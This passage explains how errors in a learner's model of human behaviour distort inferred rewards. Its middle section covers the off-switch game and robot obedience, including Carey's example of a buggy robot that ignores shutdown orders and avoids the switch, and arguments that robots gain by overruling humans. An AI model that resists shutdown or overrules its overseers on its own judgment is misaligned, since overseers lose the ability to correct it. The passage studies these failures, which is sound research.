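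The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

For the human test, Hong and colleagues collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The pilots tended to neglect gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's human model was a mixture of this imitation policy and a near-optimal one. As the imitation policy's share rose, both the KL divergence and the reward error fell.

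The results are encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown weight in every experiment. The learner had no second weight to trade off against the first, so the experiments could not reproduce the reversal in the two-question example.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount rate γ, the factor by which a person scales down each further step of delay:

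KL ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × |error in γ| / ((1 − γ_assumed)(1 − γ_real))

The gridworlds have 5 actions and a reward of 3, and the learner assumes a discount rate of γ = 0.98. If the person's real γ is 0.97, the formula allows a KL divergence of up to 500. The model error vanishes as the two discount rates converge, but at realistic values the formula's upper limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

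### Which errors leave the reward intact

Skalse and Abate start from a different definition. Let f be the assumed link from rewards to behaviour and g the real one. A learner with unlimited data sees the behaviour g(R_true) and settles on some reward R for which f(R) is the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
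- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are equivalent too, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
- Every behaviour that g can produce is one that f can produce.
- f and g differ.

They use two notions of equivalence. The weaker one requires the rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
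|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any noise that makes the best actions most likely and gives every action some chance | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |

The maximum causal entropy model describes a person who values randomness in their actions as well as reward.

The two-question example fits this table. The person usually picks the better option in both kinds of question, so the learner gets the optimal policy for those questions right. Weights of (3, 1) and (1, 2) both favour more of each feature. But they give opposite rankings of two bad policies, one that always picks the worse option in feature-1 questions and one that always does so in feature-2 questions. The learner therefore ranks policies wrongly and makes bad choices once it faces trade-offs.

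### Wrong discount rates and transition models

None of the three models is robust, in either sense, to a wrong discount rate or a wrong transition model (the assumed probabilities of where each action leads). Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result for discounting, since researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or take a two-step detour. Relative to the direct route, the detour is worth the reward of its first step plus the discount factor γ times the reward of its second. At γ = 0.99, step rewards of (1, 0) and (−197, 200) both make the detour worth 1, so two people with these rewards would behave identically. At γ = 0.98, the first pair still makes it worth 1, but the second makes it worth −1. If both people discount at 0.99 and the learner acts with 0.98, any reward it infers from their behaviour will be wrong for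 one of them. A smaller error in γ has the same effect if the step rewards are larger.

A wrong transition model causes a similar confusion. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to move right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both. If the floor weren't slippery, it would earn 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

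Skalse and Abate's first analysis could not distinguish slight errors from severe ones, and they suggested that slight errors in discounting might do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* tests this with a distance called STARC. STARC removes the parts of each reward that do not affect the ranking of policies, rescales what is left to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two results. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways.

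The negative results still hold. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, a nonzero error in the discount rate or the transition model, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. This is because two rewards at a distance of 1 can produce the same behaviour, and no single answer can be less than 0.5 from both.

A model error of half a percentage point can also reverse the inferred preference. With β = 1, someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* proves that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness. Requiring rewards to have a fixed length does not help, because nearly all of that length can come from parts of the reward that have no effect on behaviour.

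### How both conclusions can hold

The squared distance used by Hong and colleagues depends on the scale of the reward. If the two-question person answered everything with β = 3, the learner would infer (3, 6), which rescales the true weights and so still ranks everything correctly. The KL divergence would be 0.14, close to the original 0.126, but the squared error would be 20 instead of 5. By this measure, a harmless error is four times as bad as one that reverses the ranking. If the true and inferred weight vectors are first rescaled to length 1, as in STARC, half the distance between them is 0 for (3, 6) and 0.38 for (3, 1).

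STARC has the opposite drawback. It treats a reversed preference of 0.01 as a complete reversal, although acting on it would reduce the person's reward very little. A designer who cares about the absolute loss could accept that error.

The two results also cover different sets of rewards. For the optimistic bound, Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best and that the fit worsens in every direction away from it. In the detour example, raising the reward of the second step by 1 and lowering that of the first by 0.98 does not change the fit for a learner that assumes γ = 0.98. The curvature c is zero in that direction, so the optimistic bound does not apply.

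Restricting the rewards can restore a guarantee. If every step's reward in the detour example is between −2 and 2, a discount error of 0.01 changes the value of the detour by at most 0.02. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the proof for transition models no longer works if the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on where the action leads. A restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Even then, the Boltzmann model preserves the whole ranking of policies only if the error has exactly the same effect as a change in β.

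The optimistic result is therefore more relevant to a learner with a few known features and questions that cover all of them, provided the model error is small compared with the curvature. The pessimistic result is more relevant to a learner that can assign any reward to any step and observes behaviour in only one environment. Because the pessimistic result describes the worst case, it does not give the probability that a person has rewards like (−197, 200), and a sensible prior might make such rewards very unlikely.

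### From point estimates to posteriors

Hong and colleagues' theorems concern maximum-likelihood estimates. The averaged bound also applies to posteriors when data are plentiful, because it limits how far the KL-closest reward can be from the true one. It limits only the error in the posterior's centre, and that error remains as the posterior narrows.

With little data, the adversarial example shifts a posterior less than it shifts a point estimate. After the single action of 0.99, the point estimate moves to the far end of the range, but the posterior odds of θ being near 1 rather than near 0 rise only by a factor of 2.7. A hundred such actions would make the posterior nearly certain that θ is near 1, but the person would almost never produce them.

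Skalse and Abate's results apply to any learner that ends up matching the observed behaviour, including a Bayesian one. Suppose the detour person has step rewards of (−197, 200), γ = 0.99 and β = 1, and the learner assumes γ = 0.98. The posterior stays spread, in proportions set by the prior, over all the rewards that make the detour worth 1 at γ = 0.98. But it rules out the true reward, whose odds against any of these rewards fall by a factor of about e^46 over 100 choices.

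Hong and colleagues point to a similar dispute in Bayesian statistics. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan measure how far a posterior average can move when the model changes slightly, for instance in total variation. They find that the average can move across almost its entire possible range if the data are precise enough. As in Theorem 2, the change to the model can be confined to a tiny region around the observed data.

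Sprungk's *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2020) gives a more reassuring result using a different measure, the change in the log-likelihood of the observed data averaged over the prior. Sprungk proves that small enough changes move the whole posterior by at most a proportional amount. The constant of proportionality can grow as data accumulate and the posterior becomes more concentrated, which weakens the guarantee.

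## A robot that decides whether to follow orders

A robot that infers what a person wants must also decide what to do when the person objects to its plan. It can learn from the objection if it is unsure of the reward, but it has little reason to listen once it is sure. If its posterior has narrowed around the wrong reward, it will therefore ignore objections that should have corrected it.

### The off-switch game

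*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this decision as a short game. The robot has a plan worth U to the human but does not know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or presses the off switch. Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is to benefit the human.

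A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Suppose the robot's belief about U is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Write U = m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. The plan goes ahead when Z > −m/s, which gives:

value of waiting = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

Without the human, the robot would take the better of m and 0. If m is positive, subtracting m turns the first term into −m·Φ(−m/s). If m is negative, there is nothing to subtract. Both cases give the same formula:

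gain from deferring = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

The gain is never negative, but it shrinks very quickly as the robot becomes more certain. With m = 1, it is about 0.083 at s = 1 and 0.00003 at s = 0.3.

In the two-question example, suppose the robot plans to give up a unit of feature 2 for a unit of feature 1. This would lower the person's reward by 1 unit, but the posterior converges to a gain of 2. If the posterior is roughly normal around that value, the robot's expected gain from deferring is 0.006 after 30 questions of each kind, 0.000008 after 100, and less than 10⁻³⁵ after 1,000. A rational person would still prevent the 1-unit loss by pressing the switch.

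### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

A tiny positive gain is still enough to make the robot wait if waiting is free and the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational human, who lets the plan go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (They write β for the inverse of the rationality coefficient.) With m = 1, the gains are:

| Robot's uncertainty s | Rational human | Human with β = 1 |
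|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00003 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The payoffs imply a simple rule for when the gain is positive. Take a positive m and compare two possible values of the plan, +u and −u. The robot's belief favours +u by a factor of exp(2mu/s²), while a press of the switch favours −u by a factor of exp(βu). The press outweighs the belief if β is greater than 2m/s², whatever the size of u. The same reasoning works for negative m, so the robot gains from deferring exactly when

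s² > 2|m|/β

The robot defers only if a single objection could change its mind. In the two-question example, m is 2 and s² is about 27 divided by the number of questions of each kind. After 1,000 questions of each kind, the robot would defer only to someone whose β it believed was above 147. A robot that assumes β = 1 would stop deferring after about seven of each kind, though the normal approximation is crude for so few answers.

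*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a very low rate of human error can be enough to make a robot act without asking. In its example, a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking her is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

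This robot would never refuse free information, because hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for itself would do no harm. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth argues that the robot's deference therefore depends on its prior. That weakens the original appeal of the off-switch game, which was that designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance.

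### The case for overruling the human

A robot is sometimes right to refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it has good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this trade-off over a series of orders. In each round, the human orders one of several actions. The robot sees the order, updates its estimate of the reward weights, and then takes whichever action is best under that estimate. What happens in one round does not affect the actions available in the next. They use two measures:

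- **Obedience** is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- **Autonomy advantage** is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with following the order.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to benefit from autonomy. The optimal robot again acts on the posterior mean of the weights, and Milli and colleagues prove that its expected advantage is never negative. This robot obeys every order only if the human is rational. If the human sometimes errs, the robot eventually follows only correct orders.

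The paper's simulations have 10 actions and 10 features, with the weights and features drawn from standard normal distributions. The human's β is 0.5 (the paper gives its inverse, a temperature of 2). As a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate learns, its autonomy advantage rises and its obedience falls. Noisier humans have more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but their orders are less informative, so the gain takes longer.

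These results assume that the robot's model is right. Under that assumption, forcing the robot to obey makes the human worse off, and the loss grows as the human errs more often.

Even a rational human can be better off if the robot does not always ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the robot knows which version the code is for. Running modern code on the old system crashes the computer, while running old code on the modern system does little harm. The average payoff is 1 if the robot always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code.

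### When the robot assumes the wrong β

Milli and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate takes the same actions with a wrong β as with the right one, because a wrong β only rescales the weights it estimates. As in the gridworlds, this requires that the length of the weight vector not be fixed.

The Bayes-optimal robot has no such protection, because its prior does not rescale with the weights. In a variant of the robot-and-rug example, the prior probability that the owner is indifferent to the rug is 80%, and the owner orders the detour once. At an assumed β of 1, the probability of "careful" rises from 20% to 40%, so the robot disobeys and takes the short cut. At an assumed β of 3, that probability rises to 83% and the robot obeys. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys in both cases.

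Milli and colleagues conclude that the approximate method may be preferable to the optimal one because it is more robust. They also prove that if any robot of this type follows the first order, so does the maximum-likelihood robot. But the theorem applies only when a single β is wrong by the same factor for every order, so it does not cover the two-question example.

Suppose the person in that example now gives orders. Some of these orders trade a unit of one feature against a unit of the other, with β = 1 for these trade-offs. The table compares a robot that has learned the true weights with one that has learned (3, 1).

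| Kind of order | Orders that are right | Autonomy advantage with (1, 2) | Autonomy advantage with (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 95.3% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Feature 2 only | 73.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Trade-off | 73.1% | 0.27 | −0.73 |

On the two original kinds of order, the robot with the wrong weights does exactly as well as the one with the right weights. It corrects the person's slips, so anyone who tested it only on those orders would conclude it should have more autonomy. But on orders that involve trade-offs, it overrules every correct order and follows every mistaken one.

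The robot also learns from trade-off orders. After 1,000 orders of each original kind, about 480 trade-off orders would be enough to correct the ranking. By then the robot will have overruled the person about 350 times, each time wrongly.

### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues also gave the maximum-likelihood robot the wrong set of features. With irrelevant extra features, it was more obedient than with the right set, and its advantage still converged to the maximum. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, in which case the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

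The robot follows an order only if some set of feature weights would make that action the best. Suppose three actions have feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the second action strictly better than both others, so if a person orders it, the robot treats the order as a mistake, even if the person has a good reason that the features leave out. If the robot knows only one feature, at most two of ten actions can be best, the ones with the highest and lowest values of that feature. Extra features let the robot make sense of more orders, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

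This also gives the robot a way to check for missing features. For an initial period (ten orders in the experiment), it obeys every order and checks whether it would have followed that order based on an estimate from that order alone. With the right features, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it finds too often that it would have disobeyed, it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate.

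In the simulations, this test improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. But it detects only errors that make some orders impossible to explain. In the two-question example, every order is a choice between two options, and whichever one the person chooses, some weights favour it. The robot would therefore pass the test with a perfect score and then begin to overrule the person.

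### Errors that the posterior does not cover

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when the robot's reward function contains a bug. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows.

In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot takes the risky action for either value of θ, and no order can change that. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, because none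 is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot is uncertain about θ but certain about the formula, so it learns nothing from a shutdown order that would change its plan. Carey notes that a wrong prior could easily have the same effect. The theorems by Milli and Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues do not apply here because they assume the robot has the correct posterior.

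A rule that forces the robot to shut down on command raises the average payoff to 0.9. The human orders the safe action and then a shutdown, so a working robot gets a payoff of 1 before it stops, and a faulty one stops before it does any damage. The rule fails if the faulty robot can take a route that gives the human no chance to press the switch. Carey tries rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large enough reward makes a working robot shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would otherwise expect to get, even a slight benefit from avoiding the switch makes the robot avoid it.

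Carey also describes an error that the test for missing features would not detect. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one. Its predictions look perfect while it watches the human choose the good action, but once the test is over, it performs the bad action in every round. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders permanently.

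Carey prefers a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately and that works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. The robot would also need some incentive to keep the module in place. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not build one. The examples are deliberately simple, and the 10% error rate is an assumption, so the examples show how the incentive to obey can fail but not how often it would.

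### A robot that learns before it decides whether to ask

In the original off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot instead learns from pairwise preferences that the human sends it, some of them mistaken because the human is boundedly rational. The robot computes a posterior over the human's utility function and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer.

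Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. If the human makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, and an uncertain robot defers only if its uncertainty is large enough to outweigh the human's errors.

In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, a robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Robots using three other methods, which represented uncertainty, all deferred in some cases and made similar decisions to one another. Two of these methods used normal approximations to the posterior.

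This is compatible with Milli and colleagues' finding that a point estimate makes a robot more obedient at first, because the two robots hear from the human at different times. Milli's robot hears the order before it acts and adjusts its estimate to fit the order. Benavoli's robot has to decide whether to ask before it hears the answer, and a point estimate gives it no reason to expect the answer to matter.

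The simulated robots were given the correct prior and noise level, so the experiment tests the effect of ignoring uncertainty, not of a wrong noise model. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a shared, correct prior is unlikely in practice. A robot with the wrong noise model can represent its uncertainty faithfully and still end up as unlikely to ask as one with a point estimate, because its posterior narrows anyway. If communication carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty will not defer even to a rational human, and a nearly certain robot will do the same for any appreciable penalty.

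The way people give feedback can also make them look less reliable than they are. A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), considers someone who must choose between two options that they cannot compare. The person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, which looks like noise to the robot. A robot that infers a lower β from this must be more uncertain before it will defer, even on questions where the person has a clear preference. The paper suggests letting people answer that they cannot choose.

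### When no action can correct the robot

A wrong human model can also limit what the person is able to tell the robot. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot who take turns adding one block each to two already in place. The person wants either shape X, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape Y, which needs one at the side and one on top.

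The robot treats the person as an expert working alone. Such an expert would always start at the side for X but could start with either block for Y, so a block at the side at most doubles the odds of X. If the robot's initial probability for X is b, its updated probability cannot exceed 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes the person to be.

If b is below 1/3, that limit is below 1/2, and the robot completes shape Y. A person who wants X then has no move that would lead the robot to build it, because placing the block on top makes the robot certain of Y.

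Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a robot that expects the person to choose informative actions. It treats a block at the side as a request for X and a block on top as a request for Y, and it can build either shape whatever its initial belief. They argue that this makes the robot easier to control even if its model of the person is inaccurate. But the new model also gives each action more influence on the robot, including actions that the person did not intend as a signal. A person who wants Y but happens to start at the side would now get X, a mistake the original robot would often have avoided.

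### Making the robot less certain

A designer could also try to preserve the incentive to defer by making the robot less certain than its data imply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a robot that receives a noisy observation of the human's preference. The robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful to the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that too little uncertainty makes a robot hard to correct and too much makes it ineffective.

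A robot with the wrong noise model can need much more uncertainty before it will defer to a person. In the two-question example, after 1,000 questions of each kind, the robot would have to multiply its posterior variance by about 147 to defer to a person with β = 1. This factor grows in proportion to the number of questions.

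## Tempered posteriors and the weight given to each observation

A designer can make a learner less certain by giving each observation less weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the full likelihood, whereas a tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power first:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

The power w is the learning rate. At w = 1 the formula is ordinary Bayes, at w = 0 the learner ignores the data, and at w = 0.1 ten answers count as much as one. The robot that had to multiply its posterior variance by 147 before it would defer could get that increase by setting w = 1/147. Jewson notes that statisticians have mostly been interested in values below 1, to guard against overconfidence when the model is wrong.

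### What a fixed power changes

With a flat prior, the log of the tempered posterior is w times the log-likelihood, plus a constant. Multiplying a curve by w leaves its peak where it was and multiplies its curvature by w. The covariance therefore becomes H⁻¹/(wn), and every standard deviation grows by a factor of 1/√w. The odds between two rewards become:

posterior odds ≈ prior odds × exp(w × n × (KL(θ′) − KL(θ)))

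For any fixed w above zero, the exponent grows in proportion to n, so the posterior still concentrates on the KL-closest reward, though this takes 1/w times as much data.

In the two-question example, tempering changes how many standard deviations separate the false gap of 2 between the weights from zero:

| Questions of each kind | w | Standard deviation of the gap | False gap in standard deviations |
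|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.165 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.165 | 12 |

At w = 0.01 and 1,000 questions of each kind, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1.2 to 5.2. It is still centred on 2 and contains the true value of −1 only because it is so wide. The interval excludes the true value again once w times the number of questions of each kind exceeds about 12.

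A robot that has to act immediately doesn't benefit from the wider posterior, because it acts on the posterior mean, which still favours feature 1. Tempering helps more if the prior contains good information. At w = 0.01, a prior that favoured the true weights by a million to one would delay the wrong conclusion by about 11,000 questions, compared with 110 without tempering.

### Why tempering differs from assuming a lower β

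Tempering and lowering β both make a learner more cautious, but only lowering β changes which reward fits best. Tempering raises the whole choice probability, including the sum in its denominator, to the power w. Replacing β with wβ changes the terms inside that sum. In the two-question example, a learner that keeps β = 1 and sets w = 0.1 still infers weights of (3, 1), while a learner that assumes β = 0.1 infers (30, 10).

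The two corrections give the same posterior in the robot-and-rug example because the careful and indifferent owners have equal and opposite reward differences. With either correction, five detours raise the probability of "careful" to 62%.

Giving different observations different weights has the same effect on the limit as changing how often each kind of question comes up. With only the two original kinds of question, this doesn't change the limit, since each kind alone determines one reward weight. With trade-off questions included, it can help a lot. If the learner asks all three kinds equally often but weights each single-feature answer by 0.1, the limit moves from (1.49, 1.88) to about (1.29, 2.20). The ratio of the reward weights rises from 1.26 to 1.71, closer to the true value of 2. But the designer has to know which answers to distrust, and a single w for the whole dataset doesn't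 identify them.

### A regression in which ordinary Bayes goes astray

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) makes the best-known case for tempering. It studies a problem that the earlier limit theorems don't cover, which is that the ordinary Bayesian posterior may not concentrate near the KL-closest model at any practical sample size.

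In their simplest experiment, a coin toss decides each observation. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus normal noise. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The learner averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The flat line y = 0 is still the best predictor and the KL-closest model. The prior gives the simplest model substantial probability.

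Even so, after 100 observations the posterior favours wiggly curves that predict badly. The observations produced when the coin lands tails look harmless because they lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise level the same for every observation, ordinary Bayes worked very well.

This happens because an average of many curves can come closer to the truth in KL divergence than any single model with constant noise, even though most of the curves in it are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. A complicated curve can pass close to the noisy points, which makes a small noise variance plausible, and a small variance predicts the points at zero very well. Away from zero the curves disagree, so their average makes suitably wide predictions there.

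A general result by Barron guarantees that the averaged predictions do nearly as well as the best single model, or better, but not that the posterior puts its weight on good models. In one simulated run, the averaged predictions were so far ahead of the best model by about the 90th observation that, under the learner's own assumptions, a lead that large had a probability below e⁻³⁰.

The main experiment replaced the polynomials with up to 50 independent predictors, of which only four matter. Ordinary Bayes again selected models that were far too large and was overconfident about its predictions. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, but do not prove, that it might never recover with infinitely many. Grünwald and Langford had already proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem.

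### How SafeBayes picks w

A small enough w removes the problem. Write f* for the true density and θ* for the KL-closest parameter. Tempering gives the same posterior as ordinary Bayes with a different set of models:

f*(x, y) × (f(y | x, θ) / f(y | x, θ*))^w

At θ = θ* the ratio is 1, so this set contains the true distribution. If w is small enough that every member has total probability at most 1, the learner is in effect using a correctly specified model, and the usual convergence results apply. However, it learns more slowly, by a factor of about 1/w.

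Calculating the right w this way requires knowing f*, so Grünwald and van Ommen estimate w with an algorithm called SafeBayes. It tries 25 values of w, from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, and before each observation it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones. It then adds to a running total the expected log-loss of predicting that observation with a parameter drawn at random from this posterior. SafeBayes keeps the w with the smallest total.

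SafeBayes must score single draws from the posterior. Suppose the posterior is split equally between two models that gave the actual outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has a log-loss of 0.69, but the average of their separate log-losses is 1.20. The usual score would therefore favour a posterior full of bad models whose errors cancel out, while the SafeBayes score penalises it. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead chose w by maximising the ordinary marginal likelihood, the predictions were as bad as before.

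In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose w ≈ 0.4 after 100 observations and predicted well. In the main experiment it needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, as expected when half the observations carry almost no information. It quickly found the right number of predictors and performed only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite De Heide's finding that SafeBayes clearly outperformed ordinary Bayes on Seattle airport temperatures and London air pollution.

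SafeBayes is useful in these experiments because the KL-closest model contains the right regression line. Unequal noise around a line doesn't change the average outcome, but in a choice model it changes the choice rates from which the learner infers the reward. SafeBayes would therefore give the two-question learner little help. Weights of (3, 1) reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, so no average of models can do better and SafeBayes has no hypercompression to detect. In simulations with a correct model and a suitable prior, SafeBayes usually chose w = 1/2 or 1/4. At w = 1/4, the false gap would still be 6 standard deviations from zero after 1,000 questions of each kind. In the paper's supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that SafeBayes can't solve some problems with misspecified models.

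### A posterior that stops narrowing

With a fixed w, the learner still becomes falsely confident given enough data. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, prevent this by letting w shrink as data accumulate. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that do follow the model. Their learner conditions on the ideal data lying within some KL divergence R of the observed data, rather than on the exact observations. Since the designer won't know R, R is given an exponential prior with mean 1/α.

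The result, called a coarsened posterior, is close to a tempered posterior with:

w = α / (α + n)

The effective sample size is w × n = αn/(α + n). It is close to n while n is small and never exceeds α, so the posterior keeps a minimum width however much data arrives.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with trials that either succeed or fail. They compare the hypothesis that the success rate is exactly 50% with one that allows any rate. To tolerate a distortion of about ε = 0.02 in the observed rate, they set α = 1/(2ε²) = 1,250. Suppose the true rate is 50% but corruption raises the observed rate to 51%. After 100,000 trials, the 50% hypothesis has a probability of about one in two million under ordinary Bayes. Its coarsened probability levels off at about 96%. If the observed rate is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.3%, so the method can still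 reject a hypothesis that is badly wrong.

Coarsening also keeps the robot from becoming confident in either the careful or the indifferent owner when the real owner takes each path half the time. With 1,000 choices, a fixed w of 0.1 reduces the share of datasets in which one candidate gets more than 99% of the probability from about 87% to about 15%, but that share rises to 89% by 100,000 choices. Coarsening with α = 100 keeps both probabilities between 35% and 65% in 95% of datasets of 100,000 choices, and they approach 50% as choices accumulate.

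In the two-question example, coarsening limits the odds in favour of (3, 1) over the true weights:

posterior odds ≤ prior odds × exp(α × 0.126)

Whether this limit is useful depends on α. At α = 1,250, it limits the odds to e^158. A designer who followed Miller and Dunson's reasoning would set 1/α to the KL divergence expected at the person's real reward, which is 0.126 here. That gives an α of about 8 and limits the odds to 2.7.

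To choose that value, the designer has to know roughly how far the person's choices depart from the noise model. The designer can't learn this from the answers, since some reward fits them perfectly. Expecting too large a departure makes the learner unnecessarily uncertain, which Miller and Dunson name as the method's main disadvantage. For example, if a person with weights (1, 2) really does answer every question with β = 1, a learner with α = 8 never treats the data as more than four questions of each kind. By the normal approximation, it stays only about 70% sure that feature 2 matters more.

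### What the rules for setting w aim at

Other methods set w from the data, usually to give the posterior a meaningful width. Wu and Martin (2020) tested SafeBayes against three of these methods in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*.

| Rule | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Good predictions from single draws | Scores a grid of w values on the data in sequence |
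| Holmes and Walker | Information gained from the data | Matches the expected gain to that of ordinary Bayes under a correct model |
| Lyddon and colleagues | Spread of bootstrap estimates | Matches the information in the posterior to that in a bootstrap distribution |
| Syring and Martin | Coverage | Adjusts w until 95% of bootstrap regions contain the original estimate |

A bootstrap resamples the dataset many times to see how much an estimate varies. Syring and Martin's rule treats the original estimate as the true value, computes a tempered posterior for each resampled dataset, and counts how often the posterior's 95% region contains that value. If the count is too low, the rule lowers w. This takes much more computation than Lyddon and colleagues' rule, which gives w by a formula.

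Wu and Martin began with a normal model that assumes the wrong variance. The ideal w is the assumed variance divided by the real variance. If the real standard deviation is 2 and the model assumes 1, w = 1/4 doubles the posterior's width and raises coverage from 67% to 95%. The rules of Lyddon and colleagues and of Syring and Martin kept coverage near 95% however wrong the assumed variance was. Coverage under SafeBayes and under Holmes and Walker's rule fell as the error grew.

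In linear regression with noise that depended strongly on one of the predictors, only Syring and Martin's rule reached 95% coverage. The average error of the estimates hardly differed between rules, as expected if w affects only the width. Wu and Martin recommend Syring and Martin's rule for coverage, but note that nobody has proved it works in general.

Their logistic regression experiment is closer to reward learning, because the data are yes-or-no answers and the assumed curve is wrong. Patients report whether a treatment helped, and the analyst wants to estimate the size of improvement that patients have a 50% chance of noticing. Unlike a KL-closest parameter, this threshold has a true value that doesn't depend on the model. With a mild error in the curve, coverage of the true threshold was reasonable but fell as the sample grew. With larger errors, every rule performed poorly. Switching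 to a loss that counts misclassified patients restored coverage, but it also changed what the posterior estimates.

The calibration rules restore coverage of the KL-closest parameter, so they restore coverage of the true one only if the two agree. In the original two-question example, the posterior already has the right width around (3, 1), so with plentiful data all three rules give w ≈ 1 and the posterior's intervals still miss the person's weights.

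### One number cannot correct every width

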